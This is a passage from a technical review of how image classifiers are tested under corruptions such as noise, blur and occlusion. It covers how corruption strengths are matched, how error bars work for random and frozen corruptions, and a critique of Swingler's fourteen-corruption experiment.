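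Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, used PSNR and SSIM to calibrate five levels of ten corruptions. They tested three classifiers that describe an image with named concepts before choosing a label. On ImageNet, the classifiers had 70% to 76% accuracy on clean images. At level 5, accuracy was 5% to 9% with Gaussian noise but 47% to 54% with masked patches. The researchers chose the top levels so that accuracy fell clearly but stayed above chance. This doesn't make the corruptions equally strong, so the gap doesn't show that global corruptions are worse. The order also depended on the images. On a set of bird photographs, masked patches were no longer the mildest corruption for any of the three classifiers.

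Even within one corruption, a stronger setting can be easier for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests nine models that answer questions about images. On both question sets, glass blur reduced their average performance most at the low level and least at the high level.

These mismatches have led researchers to look for quality measures that predict model performance. In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) tested four measures that score an image without using the clean original. They used the scores to predict whether each of three classifiers would label each ImageNet-C image correctly. The area under the curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

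Drenkow and Unberath explain this with a causal argument. A quality score and a classifier both take the image as input, but nothing ensures that they respond to the same features. The same haze could still lower both the score and the accuracy, so the argument doesn't rule out a correlation across images. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence, though it doesn't cover PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS, which all need the clean original. Their own measure, which uses information about the classification task, predicts performance better.

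In *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025) made 250 degraded versions of each of 10,000 photographs, with the damage spread evenly or concentrated on either the object or the background. They recorded the responses of 75 models and trained a measure to predict them. This measure did better than measures designed for human vision, but was still weak on damage to the background. *ML-CLIPSim* (2026) compares features from several layers of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, because CLIP's final summary of an image can be too coarse to reflect damage to a small but important area. Both approaches could help match local corruptions in strength. But matching strengths on a scale that predicts accuracy well also removes some of the differences in accuracy that a robustness test is meant to find.

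### Scales that use human performance

A tester can also strengthen each corruption until people start to fail, and treat those strengths as equivalent. This gives the levels a clear meaning, because a model that fails at a lower strength has failed on images that people can still recognise.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured people and models across a continuous range of strengths. Their scale uses visual information fidelity, or VIF, an estimate of how much of the original's visual information a person could still extract from the corrupted image. They define visual change as

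Δᵥ = max(0, 1 − VIF)

so 0 means no loss of quality and 1 means that all the information is gone. They apply random settings of a corruption to random images, calculate Δᵥ for each result, and sort the results into 40 bins. They then fit a smooth, falling curve to the accuracy in the bins. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over the whole range.

Sorting by Δᵥ has an advantage over fixed settings because the same setting can affect two photographs differently. Brightening, for example, can hide an object in a bright photograph but reveal one in a dark photograph. Sorting by Δᵥ also shows which strengths a benchmark misses. For the nine ImageNet-C corruptions that Shen and colleagues checked, the five standard levels covered only 33% to 59% of the Δᵥ range. Almost no images with Gaussian noise had a Δᵥ below 0.5, so the benchmark couldn't distinguish models that differ mainly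 under faint noise. Two versions of one noise-trained model had nearly the same ImageNet-C accuracy but different averages over the full range.

The human results come from 7,718 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Their accuracy usually fell slowly up to a turning point and then much faster, and the turning point came at different values of Δᵥ for different corruptions. The same amount of visual change can therefore be harder for people under one corruption than another, so a tester who wants the human limit should use the turning point measured for each corruption.

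The human curves for the different noises, however, were statistically indistinguishable. This group includes impulse noise, which is local, and Gaussian and uniform noise, which are global. VIF thus made local and global noise comparable by human performance. But above about 0.8, models did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, while people did equally well with both.

The evidence doesn't extend to images with hidden regions, because none of the 14 corruptions covers part of the picture with a box or patch. A box over a dog's face and one over the grass can have similar VIF but very different effects on recognition, so testers need new human data for such corruptions. To decide when existing data can be reused, Shen and colleagues suggest asking people whether two images have the same corruption. If they do no better than chance, the tester can reuse the data. In their study,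 this check took about five minutes, compared with about five and a half hours for the full experiment.

A simpler human check is to ask people which strength looks reasonable. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for models that estimate motion and depth, with one strength for each of 20 corruptions. The researchers adjusted most corruptions to an SSIM of about 0.7 but used about 0.2 for noise, because SSIM is more sensitive to noise than to blur. In 140 comparisons, people saw a corruption at SSIM values of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2 and picked the version that looked clearly but reasonably degraded. Their picks matched the researchers' choice 87% of the time. This supports a separate target for noise, but the three options were far apart, and all five corruptions tested were global.

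Corruptions with the same SSIM can still differ considerably in squared error. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.115, on a scale from 0 to 1, and impulse noise on 7.5% of pixels both have an SSIM of 0.20, but the impulse noise has at least 40% more squared error. Brightening by 0.39 has more than ten times the squared error of the Gaussian noise before clipping, but its SSIM is 0.70, which indicates a much milder corruption.

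### Choosing a rule and reporting the match

Testers can also match corruptions by their effect on a reference model. Siedel and colleagues chose strengths by hand for nine norms so that a standard model lost a comparable amount of accuracy under each. On small photographs, the strongest sparse corruption replaced 12% of the colour values with the minimum or maximum, while the strongest uniform noise changed every value by up to 0.15. The sparse corruption has at least four times the squared error of the uniform noise, so at equal squared error the noise would probably have reduced that model's accuracy more. Because the strengths were matched on that model's accuracy, only other models can show a difference between the two corruptions.

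| Rule | Suits | Can mislead when |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The same local corruption at different extents | One corruption is global, or some altered pixels matter more than others |
| MSE, PSNR or L2 | Different kinds of noise | One corruption brightens or fades large areas |
| L0 | Sparse changes of similar size | The sizes of the changes differ |
| L∞ | Small changes with a strict limit per value | A few pixels change completely |
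| SSIM | Blur, compression and other losses of structure | One corruption is noise |
| LPIPS | Different types of damage with a similar overall appearance | The tested model resembles the network inside LPIPS |
| VIF or human failure point | Comparing models with people | VIF stands in for human data on hidden objects |
| Loss in a reference model | Comparing other models with the reference | The tester wants to know which corruption is worse for the reference |

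A tester can match two corruptions by choosing a target, such as an average PSNR of 20 dB over a few dozen images, and adjusting the setting of each corruption until it reaches that target. Local corruptions need several draws per image. The spread also matters, because a fixed setting may barely affect one photograph and ruin another.

It's best to report at least two measures, one for the size of the pixel changes and one for appearance or human performance. For example, a tester could match a local and a global corruption on PSNR, report LPIPS alongside it, and give the local corruption's coverage. Repeating the comparison with the corruptions matched on LPIPS shows whether the conclusion depends on which measure was matched. If the local corruption is worse under one match and the global one under the other, the tester should report both results.

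## How random and fixed corruptions differ in their effect on a classifier

A fixed corruption and a random one can lower accuracy by the same amount but differ in whether the same images fail every time. Suppose accuracy falls to 70% under both a uniform blur and Gaussian noise. The blur is deterministic, so the classifier fails on the same 30% of images in every run. The noise is random, so the classifier can fail on a partly different set of images when the tester draws new noise.

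### Chances of success and fixed results

Under a random corruption at a given level, the classifier has a probability pᵢ of labelling each image i correctly, taken over all possible draws. Under a fixed corruption, pᵢ is either 0 or 1 if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, as most classifiers do. Models that write out their answers often choose words at random, so their pᵢ can be between 0 and 1 even under a fixed blur. In Swingler's suite, the ordinary local corruptions are also the random ones, so the difference between random and fixed corruptions can be mistaken for an effect of locality.

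An average over images does not show how much pᵢ varies from image to image. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated pᵢ for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added random noise of up to 0.03 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Images that the network labelled correctly without noise were still labelled correctly in 97.64% of draws on average. But only 89.82% of these images were labelled correctly in at least 99% of draws, and about 5% were mislabelled in more than one draw in ten. Together with the share labelled correctly in at least 95% of draws, these figures imply that the worst 5% of images accounted for at least 47% of the errors.

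These percentages cover only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added. A network trained on adversarial perturbations scored higher than the ordinary network, at 99.63%, but its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 83.83% against 94.85%. Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives 83.5% for the adversarially trained network and 92.6% for the ordinary one, so the ordinary network was right more often at this faint level of noise.

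### How far measured accuracy can be off

A tester who runs R independent draws on each of N randomly chosen images gets a measured accuracy with the variance

(Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/R) / N

where E is the average over images. A single draw is like a coin toss that succeeds with probability pᵢ, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging R draws divides that by R. Var(pᵢ) is there because some images are harder than others, and another sample of images would have a different mix. More draws reduce only the variance that comes from the draws. More images reduce both.

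*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for tests of language models, with repeated answers to a question in place of repeated draws. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two sources of variance "data noise" and "prediction noise".

With one draw per image, the formula reduces to μ(1 − μ)/N, where μ is the average accuracy. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is therefore the same for random and fixed corruptions. For 590 images at 50% accuracy it is √(0.25/590), or about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about four points either way. The corruptions differ only when the tester adds draws:

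| How the 50% accuracy arises, with 590 images | 1 draw | 4 draws | 10 draws | Unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the images always pass, half always fail | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Chances spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Every image has a 50% chance | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The entries are standard errors in percentage points. The top row applies to every deterministic corruption, where repetition adds no information. In the middle row, four draws halve the variance, but no number of draws can remove more than two-thirds of it.

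If a tester can run only a fixed number of classifications and has plenty of labelled images, one draw on each of many images always gives an average at least as precise as several draws on each of fewer images. Extra draws per image are useful when labelled images are scarce or when the tester needs to know about individual images.

Two draws per image are enough to estimate how much additional draws would help. The classifier is right on one draw of image i and wrong on the other with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so half the share of images where this happens estimates E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]. If accuracy is 50% and this happens for a third of the images, the estimate is 1/6, as in the middle row of the table.

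Treating repeated draws on the same image as independent is a common shortcut that makes the results look too precise. In the middle row, counting ten draws on 590 images as 5,900 independent results gives a standard error of 0.65 points instead of the correct 1.3. Miller recommends averaging the results for each image first, then calculating the standard error across those averages.

The other shortcut is to repeat the whole test and report the spread between runs. Wang objects that this leaves out the variance due to the choice of test items. In the middle row, single-draw runs on the same images would have a standard deviation of 1.7 points instead of 2.1. Under a deterministic corruption, every run would give the same accuracy, but that accuracy would still have a standard error of 2.1 points as an estimate for new images. Variation between runs is the right measure only if the tester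 cares only about those 590 images.

The formula also assumes a separate draw for each image. If a tester applies one random mask to every image, a mask that happens to miss the centre makes the whole set easier. If accuracy varies between masks with a standard deviation of three points, a test with one mask has a standard error of at least three points even with a million images, and only using more masks can bring it below three points.

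### Average, worst-of-k and majority-vote accuracy

Repeated draws allow three kinds of accuracy:

- Average accuracy is the mean of pᵢ over the images.
- Worst-of-k accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right in all k draws, which has an expected value of E[pᵢᵏ].
- Majority-vote accuracy is the share of images for which more than half of the draws give the correct label.

An image with a 70% chance of success passes ten independent draws in a row only 0.7¹⁰ of the time, or 3%, so it fails at least once 97% of the time. Yet a majority vote over eleven draws is right 92% of the time. The same classifier can therefore look very unreliable or quite dependable on that image. Three sets of images with the same average show what the other two measures add:

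| Images in the set | Average | Right in all 10 draws | Majority vote over 11 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image has a 70% chance | 70% | 3% | 92% |
| 40% always pass, 60% have a 50% chance | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 70% always pass, 30% always fail | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Under a deterministic corruption, the three measures are always equal. A vote over repeated runs can't rescue an image that fails every time.

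Voting can also make results worse. If a classifier has a 30% chance of labeling an image correctly on each draw, it will be correct in a majority of eleven draws only 8% of the time. With many possible labels, the correct one may be the most frequent answer without a majority, so a tester should state which of the two the vote requires.

A majority vote over many draws removes nearly all the randomness of the draws, but it can widen the error bars. If the images' chances of being classified correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, voting makes success or failure almost certain for nearly every image. The variance between images then rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and the standard error for 590 images returns to 2.1 points, compared with 1.2 for an average over the same draws. Miller makes this argument against lowering the randomness of a language model's answers just to get steadier scores. Majority-vote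 accuracy is worth measuring if the deployed system will vote.

Worst-of-k accuracy depends heavily on k. An image that passes 99% of draws has a 90% chance of passing ten in a row but only a 37% chance of passing a hundred, so a score means little without k. Zhang and colleagues' thresholds avoid this problem because they refer to pᵢ itself, though high thresholds take many draws to check. To show with 95% confidence that one image passes at least 99% of draws, a tester needs 299 draws without a failure.

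*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes such thresholds as a middle ground between average-case and worst-case robustness, because they tolerate a small proportion of failures. Worst-of-k testing is also in between, because the tester makes each draw without knowledge of the model but then keeps the worst result for that model. It is much weaker than an adversarial search.

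"Worst" can also refer to a whole run. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that answer questions about text, images and sound. It applied each random corruption to 273 examples in up to three versions, and reported the average accuracy and the accuracy on the worst version. Selecting the worst run lowers accuracy far less than selecting the worst draw for each image. If 590 images had chances of being classified correctly spread evenly from 0 to 1, the worst of three runs would have an accuracy of about 48.6%, while only 25% of the images would be classified correctly in all three draws.

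Kang and colleagues tested four of the models, each under the visual corruption and level that hurt it most. The worst version was 1.5 to 2.6 points below the average. Gaps this size are unsurprising with 273 examples, so they don't show that any version was unusually harmful. The published standard deviations also need checking. The lowest of three numbers can't be more than 1.41 standard deviations below their mean, but for Gemini 3 Flash the gap is 2.56 points and the published standard deviation is only 1.31.

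Kang and colleagues also removed images that people could no longer interpret. At the highest corruption level, annotators rejected 83% of the images with random occlusion but only 2% of those with noise. Removing unreadable images keeps the test fair, but those left are no longer a random sample of the corruption's results. The researchers warn that the remaining occluded images are probably easier ones, so the scores for occlusion and noise come from different selections of images. A tester who filters images this way should report how many remain at each level and compare clean and corrupted accuracy on the same images.

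### When video frames are independent draws

The 92% figure for majority voting over eleven frames applies only if the classifier's errors are independent from frame to frame. Electronic sensor noise nearly meets this condition, because most of it changes with each frame. Mud on the lens stays in place, fog changes slowly, and motion blur lasts as long as the camera keeps moving, so the errors they cause tend to repeat across frames.

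Suppose that a classifier has a 70% chance of being correct under a random draw of the corruption. With fresh noise in every frame, it fails on ten frames in a row about six times in a million. If the first frame's draw persists and nothing else changes, it fails on all ten frames 30% of the time. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, but a system that needs only one correct frame would almost never miss the object with fresh noise and would often miss it with a persistent corruption. Real video is usually somewhere in between, because the object moves behind the mud on the lens and its size and angle change.

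Dependence between frames also makes accuracy less certain. If ρ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same clip, then n frames are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, eleven frames are worth fewer than two. A test set of 590 frames taken from 59 clips of ten frames each would have a standard error of 4.8 points at 50% accuracy, instead of 2.1. If all the frames in a clip succeeded or failed together, it would be 6.5 points.

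For such data, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the covariances between results in the same group. On a reading test with many questions per passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A tester can treat each video clip as a group, just as each passage was here.

A model's predictions can be stable and still be wrong. For ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich measure the flip probability, the share of frames whose predicted label differs from that of the previous frame. For noise sequences, where frames don't build on each other, they compare each frame with the clean image instead. A model that mistakes a dog for a cat in every frame has a flip probability of zero. Testers of video systems should therefore also report accuracy and the length of each run of errors.

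### Frozen and fresh corruptions

The downloadable ImageNet-C files contain one corrupted copy of each image for each corruption and severity level, so any random draw is fixed. In the project's instructions, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly recommend using these files instead of corrupting images in memory, so that evaluation is "deterministic and consistent".

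Repeated tests on the same saved images should agree almost exactly. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for adversarial robustness that also includes common corruptions, treats corruption accuracy as deterministic because small variations in GPU calculations don't affect it. But different software versions changed clean accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of 5,000 images.

Other tools generate new random corruptions for each run. MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, a guide to testing object detectors, warns that results may vary slightly for this reason. In its results, two versions of the detector Faster R-CNN score 40.1 and 40.0 on clean images but 22.3 and 22.4 on corrupted ones. The guide doesn't report how much scores vary between runs, so the change in order could be due to chance.

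Frozen files are better for comparing models because every model gets the same lucky and unlucky draws. Suppose two identical copies of a classifier are tested on 590 images whose chances of being classified correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The copies get the same score if they share the same draws. With separate draws, one copy is right and the other wrong on a third of the images on average, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points.

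To compare different models, the tester should subtract their results image by image and calculate the standard error of those differences. If two models are each 50% accurate and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the 590 images, this standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.9 if the scores are treated as independent. In Wang's example of a test with 164 programming problems, pairing the results and averaging repeated answers cut the difference needed for statistical significance from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. The size of that gain depends on how random language models' answers are, so it doesn't apply directly to image corruptions.

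A frozen set with one draw per image doesn't reveal the values of pᵢ, so it can't distinguish a classifier that always fails on 30% of the images from one that fails on every image 30% of the time. It also can't measure worst-of-k or majority-vote accuracy, and its perfect repeatability can make a result look more certain than it is. Developers who repeatedly choose models by their scores on the same files may also favor models that suit those particular draws. Freezing alone doesn't bias the average, and with the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, the standard error of that average is about 0.2 points or less at each level. The choice of draw matters much more for small test sets and for individual classes.

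Frozen and fresh draws can be compared fairly only if the images for both are stored in the same format. Otherwise, the loss of accuracy that Ford and colleagues traced to JPEG compression could be mistaken for an effect of the draws.

A tester can keep the benefits of frozen files and still estimate pᵢ by saving several draws per image without lossy compression. Computing each random seed from the image's name, the corruption, the level and the draw number would do the same with less storage. *Classical Versus Deep Mirror-Symmetry Scoring* (2026), a comparison of thirteen methods for finding lines of symmetry, seeded the position of a covering square separately for each image, which makes the corruption repeatable without putting the square in the same place in every picture. Keeping some seeds unused until the final test helps prevent tuning to the saved draws.

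### Errors under noise and the nearest mistake

For Gaussian noise, the share of noisy copies of an image that a classifier gets wrong also indicates how close the image is to one it misclassifies. In 2019, Ford and colleagues used this link to argue that adversarial perturbations were an expected result of ordinary errors under noise, two problems that researchers had often treated separately.

They started from the simple case of a flat boundary between correct and incorrect answers. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value, and the boundary is at distance d from it. Noise parallel to the boundary can't cause an error, so only the noise perpendicular to it matters. That component follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ as the noise on each value. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds d, which gives

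d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore at a distance of 0.23, measured by the L2 norm.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values, so the noise typically moves an image by about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, which is 24 times the distance to the nearest error. Random noise still rarely causes an error because almost all of this movement is in directions that don't approach the boundary, whereas an adversarial perturbation moves the image straight towards it.

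Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the distances to the nearest errors that an adversarial search could find. For several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most results were close to the prediction. An adversarially trained network differed most, and its errors were further away than predicted. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 were labelled "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. A low failure rate for one wrong label doesn't rule out a much closer error with another.

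A related result holds for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier's error rate μ on noisy copies of an image is below 50%, the median distance from those copies to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median reaches this limit when the boundary is flat. The bound applies to distances from the noisy copies, whereas the flat-boundary formula estimates the distance from the clean image.

*PRBench* shows that a low error rate under random noise can provide little protection against an attack. One of Zhang and colleagues' networks, trained on uniform noise, stayed correct in 99.12% of draws on average but had an accuracy of 0% under their strongest attack. This is unsurprising given the formula. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017, so an image misclassified in 1% of draws would have an error at a distance of about 0.04, while an attack that can change every value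 by 0.03 can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.7.

The formula applies to Gaussian noise and, approximately, to other noise that changes many values independently. A randomly placed box also gives each image a failure rate, but the formula can't convert that rate into a distance because the changes inside the box depend on the picture and the fill colour. A deterministic corruption gives only one result per level. If an image fails under a fixed blur, the nearest error is no farther away than the size of the change the blur made, but passing gives no lower limit on that distance.

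## Reading accuracy against level: an experiment with fourteen corruptions

A degradation profile is the curve of a model's performance against corruption level. Swingler argued that this curve matters as much as a model's accuracy on clean images, and drew it for three well-known networks. Black boxes covering 3% of the pixels halved one network's accuracy. Fading the whole picture to black had the same effect only once brightness fell to about an eighth of the original. The experiment can't establish that local corruptions are worse than global ones.

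### The design and its three measures

The networks were ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and InceptionV3, all convolutional, with the standard ImageNet weights from the Keras software library. Swingler took 590 images from the ImageNet training set, all of which ResNet50 classified correctly. He resized them and ran each network once on every image at each of 30 levels. He counts fourteen "operators" but describes fifteen, one of which is an adversarial method. The other fourteen are corruptions, eight of them local and six global.

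At each level he recorded accuracy and the correct label's rank and probability. Rank is the label's position when the model's thousand labels are sorted from most to least probable, starting at zero. Guessing would give an average rank of about 500.

The three measures respond at different stages of failure. Suppose the probability of the correct label, "dog", falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the runner-up has 0.3. Only the probability changes, while accuracy and rank stay the same. Once "dog" is no longer ranked first, rank distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. A system that can use context might recover the correct label from second place but is unlikely to recover it from 400th.

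A few images can dominate an average rank. If 10% of the images have a rank of 500 and the rest have a rank of zero, the average is 50, the same as if every image had a rank of 50. The share of images with the correct label in the top five would distinguish these cases. Average probability also depends on how confident a model generally is, so it is better for following one model across levels than for comparing two models.

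### The point where accuracy halves

Swingler summarises each profile by the amount of corruption at which accuracy first drops below 50%. The percentages in the table are the share of pixels changed.

| Corruption | Kind | ResNet50 | EfficientNetB0 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black boxes | Local | 90 boxes (3%) | 224 boxes (8%) | 176 boxes (7%) |
| Black lines | Local | 6 lines (6%) | 10 lines (10%) | 13 lines (14%) |
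| White lines | Local | 7 lines (8%) | 12 lines (13%) | 14 lines (13%) |
| Random colours | Local | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| Random pixel swaps | Local | 9% | 13% | 22% |
| Adjacent pixel swaps | Local | 56% | 56% | 78% |
| Local blur | Local | 1,792 boxes (70%) | 896 boxes (70%) | 5,824 boxes (77%) |
| White fog | Local | Mean 151 to 187 (86%) | Mean 151 to 190 (89%) | Mean 151 to 225 (100%) |
| Global blur | Global | 4 rounds | 2 rounds | 5 rounds |
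| Fade to black | Global | Mean 151 to 18 | Mean 151 to 31 | Mean 151 to 8 |
| Fade to white | Global | Mean 151 to 250 | Mean 151 to 253 | Mean 151 to 253 |
| Fewer colours | Global | 151 colours | 8 colours | 85 colours |

Fading to grey is missing because it never halved accuracy. All three networks still got about 80% of the images right with all colour removed.

InceptionV3 was the most robust on all three measures when Swingler averaged over the corruptions. EfficientNetB0 did better on two of the corruptions, withstanding more black boxes and a much smaller palette, but it failed first under both kinds of blur and under fading to black. Anyone choosing between these two networks would need the results for each corruption.

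InceptionV3 may also have had an advantage from its input size. *Effects of Degradations on Deep Neural Network Architectures* (Roy, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) lists its input as 299 × 299 pixels and ResNet50's as 224 × 224. It is unclear which size Swingler used for InceptionV3, because his count of 5,824 blur boxes is 13 times 448, the number per level for a 224-pixel image. On a 299-pixel image, five rounds of blur would spread each point over a smaller share of the picture's width than four rounds do on a 224-pixel image. InceptionV3's lead over ResNet50 on global blur would then disappear if blur were measured as a share of width.

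The published amounts are also slightly too high, because each belongs to the first level past the halfway point. Black boxes arrive about 45 at a time, so ResNet50's accuracy halved somewhere between 45 and 90 boxes. A tester can estimate the crossing more closely by drawing a straight line between the two levels on either side of it:

half-accuracy level = k + (aₖ − h) / (aₖ − aₖ₊₁)

Here aₖ is the accuracy at level k, the last level at which accuracy is above the target h. If the models differ in clean accuracy, h should be half of each model's own.

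A steeper profile gives a more precise estimate of the crossing. With 590 images, sampling error near 50% accuracy is about four percentage points either way. That error moves the crossing by a fifth of a level if accuracy is falling by 20 points a level, and by two levels if it is falling by two points a level.

### Plateaus, cliffs and crossings

Two models' accuracy can halve at the same corruption level even if their profiles have very different shapes. Roy and colleagues plotted profiles for ResNet50, InceptionV3 and several other networks on photographs in eight classes. JPEG compression had almost no effect on any of them until the quality setting fell to 20. ResNet50's accuracy then dropped sharply, while InceptionV3 still did well near zero. Levels on the flat part of such a profile can't distinguish the models, so a tester should space levels closely around the drop. These settings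 aren't comparable with Swingler's because Roy and colleagues corrupted the images before resizing them.

Testing at a single mild level can hide differences between corruptions. At level 1, one of the concept-based classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested had 59% to 62% accuracy under motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and random pixel dropout. At level 5, its accuracy was 31% under JPEG compression, 18% under motion blur and 8% under Gaussian noise.

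Profiles can also cross. Under uniform noise, Shen and colleagues found that DeiT-B, a vision transformer, did better than its smaller relative DeiT-S until the visual change reached about 0.8 on their scale from 0 to 1. Beyond that point it fell well below DeiT-S. They handle crossings between human and model curves by measuring the lead in each direction separately. The same method works for two models A and B with curves s_A and s_B:

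lead of A = ∫ max(0, s_A(v) − s_B(v)) dv

where v is the visual change. Swapping A and B gives the other lead. If only one lead is above zero, one model is at least as good throughout. If both are, the better choice depends on how strong the corruption will be in use.

Shen and colleagues also draw profiles of consistency, the share of images that the model labels the same way when corrupted as when clean. An operator can measure this on unlabelled images from a working system. Like the flip probability, consistency doesn't replace accuracy. Under Gaussian noise, DeiT-B had higher average accuracy than a large ConvNeXt but lower consistency.

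### What coverage misses

All eight local corruptions in the suite are also random, yet the coverage needed to halve ResNet50's accuracy ranged from 3% to 86% across them. Neither locality nor randomness can explain these differences.

The two kinds of pixel swap are the most closely matched corruptions. Both are local and random, and both preserve the picture's exact set of colours, but they differ in how far the pixels move. Random swaps halved ResNet50's accuracy at 9% coverage, while adjacent swaps did so at 56%, about six times the coverage. The ratio was about four for EfficientNetB0 and about three and a half for InceptionV3.

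Part of the reason is that neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. Swapping two pixels whose values differ by D changes each by D, so the squared error at each pixel is D², which averages 2σ²(1 − ρ), where σ² is the variance of the pixel values and ρ is the correlation between the swapped pixels. If ρ is 0.95 for neighbours and zero for distant pixels, an adjacent swap causes a twentieth as much squared error as a swap of distant pixels. Adjacent swaps over 56% of the image would then cause only about a third as much squared error as random swaps over 9%, ignoring pixels that move more than once. The network did equally badly at these two levels, but the adjacent swaps look much stronger when measured by coverage and weaker when measured by squared error.

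In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), Nguyen, Assran and colleagues swapped pairs of pixels before a vision transformer cut the image into patches. As with ResNet50, the same number of swaps lowered accuracy more when pixels could move farther. But they used the same swaps for every image, in both training and testing, so the model could learn them. Moving about 40% of the pixels with no limit on distance lowered accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, and moving about 80% lowered it by 5.3. ResNet50 was not trained on swapped pixels and was tested with new random swaps in each image, so we can't tell from these results which design is more robust.

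The other comparison is between local and global blur. ResNet50 fell to half accuracy after four levels of each, when local blur covered 70% of the image and global blur covered all of it. This similarity is partly a coincidence of Swingler's settings. The two blurs differ in extent, randomness and mechanism. Global blur is a moving average that leaves no sharp borders, whereas local blur fills each rectangle with a single colour.

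Local blur is more like the black boxes, since both place small rectangles at random. But the blur rectangles had to change more than 20 times as many pixels to halve ResNet50's accuracy. Their average colour preserves some of the picture and usually makes a fainter border than black does. Jain and colleagues found a related effect. When they filled hidden regions with a blurred copy of the image instead of a set colour, the bias in ResNets' predictions shrank but didn't disappear.

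The networks also failed in the same order under both blurs, with EfficientNetB0 first, then ResNet50, then InceptionV3. Under black boxes the order was ResNet50, InceptionV3, EfficientNetB0. With three models, two unrelated corruptions would give the same order one time in six, so this is only a hint that a corruption's mechanism matters more than its extent.

### Why the suite can't settle local against global

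Dividing this suite by extent or by randomness gives the same two groups, and a third distinction of Swingler's gives almost the same ones. He calls a corruption pixel-based if it alters individual pixels and colour-based if it alters the palette. All eight local corruptions are pixel-based, and five of the six global ones are colour-based.

Global blur is the exception, since it is global, fixed and pixel-based. Swingler lists it among the most damaging corruptions for all three networks, whereas it should do about as little damage as the mild fades if extent or randomness were the main cause of harm. One case can't decide the matter, but this one better fits his conclusion that the networks tolerate changes of palette and fail on small changes at the level of pixels.

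Level numbers can be used to compare networks under one corruption, but not to compare one corruption with another, because Swingler chose the amount of corruption added at each level by experiment, aiming for near-zero accuracy after 30 levels. Placing half as many boxes per level would stretch the same profile over twice as many levels without making the network any more robust. The tuning also didn't always bring accuracy close to zero. His example pictures for 10% accuracy with InceptionV3 include only boxes, the two swaps and global blur, presumably because the other corruptions never brought accuracy that low.

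The choice of images favours ResNet50, which starts at 100% by construction. The selection doesn't guarantee the same for the other two networks, although Swingler describes all three as starting there. ResNet50's head start makes its early failures more convincing, but it makes the gap between the networks hard to measure. Using only images that all three classify correctly would give them an equal start. New images would be better still, since all three networks had learned from the training set and might do worse on pictures they hadn't seen.

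One run per level also leaves each image's own chance of failure unknown. Some published entries need checking against the code:

| Entry | Problem |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent (the adversarial method) | The label "local" is doubtful, and EfficientNetB0 needs four steps in the text but five in the table |
| Local blur | Two different counts share the same 70% coverage, and 5,824 boxes have 77%, where the coverage formula gives about 98% for a 224-pixel image |
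| Fewer colours, EfficientNetB0 | Accuracy is 55% at 8 colours in the text, but the table gives 8 colours as the half-accuracy point |
| JPEG compression | The amounts are numbers of "colours" (135, 25 and 23), which is not a JPEG setting |
| Random colours | The legend for the profiles leaves this corruption out |

None of these problems affects the contrast between random and adjacent swaps, which is the most useful result in the study.

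### Newer models and the size of the holes

Swingler didn't expect his corruptions to stay difficult for long. The closest thing to a replication on newer models is an experiment by Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*. They blacked out randomly chosen square blocks in 5,000 ImageNet validation images, in steps of 10% of the blocks. Interpolating between their steps gives the share of blocks missing when accuracy reached 50%:

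| Model | Type | 16-pixel blocks | 8-pixel blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Older convolutional network | 17% | 9% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Newer convolutional network | 83% | 55% |
| ViT-B | Vision transformer | 80% | 45% |
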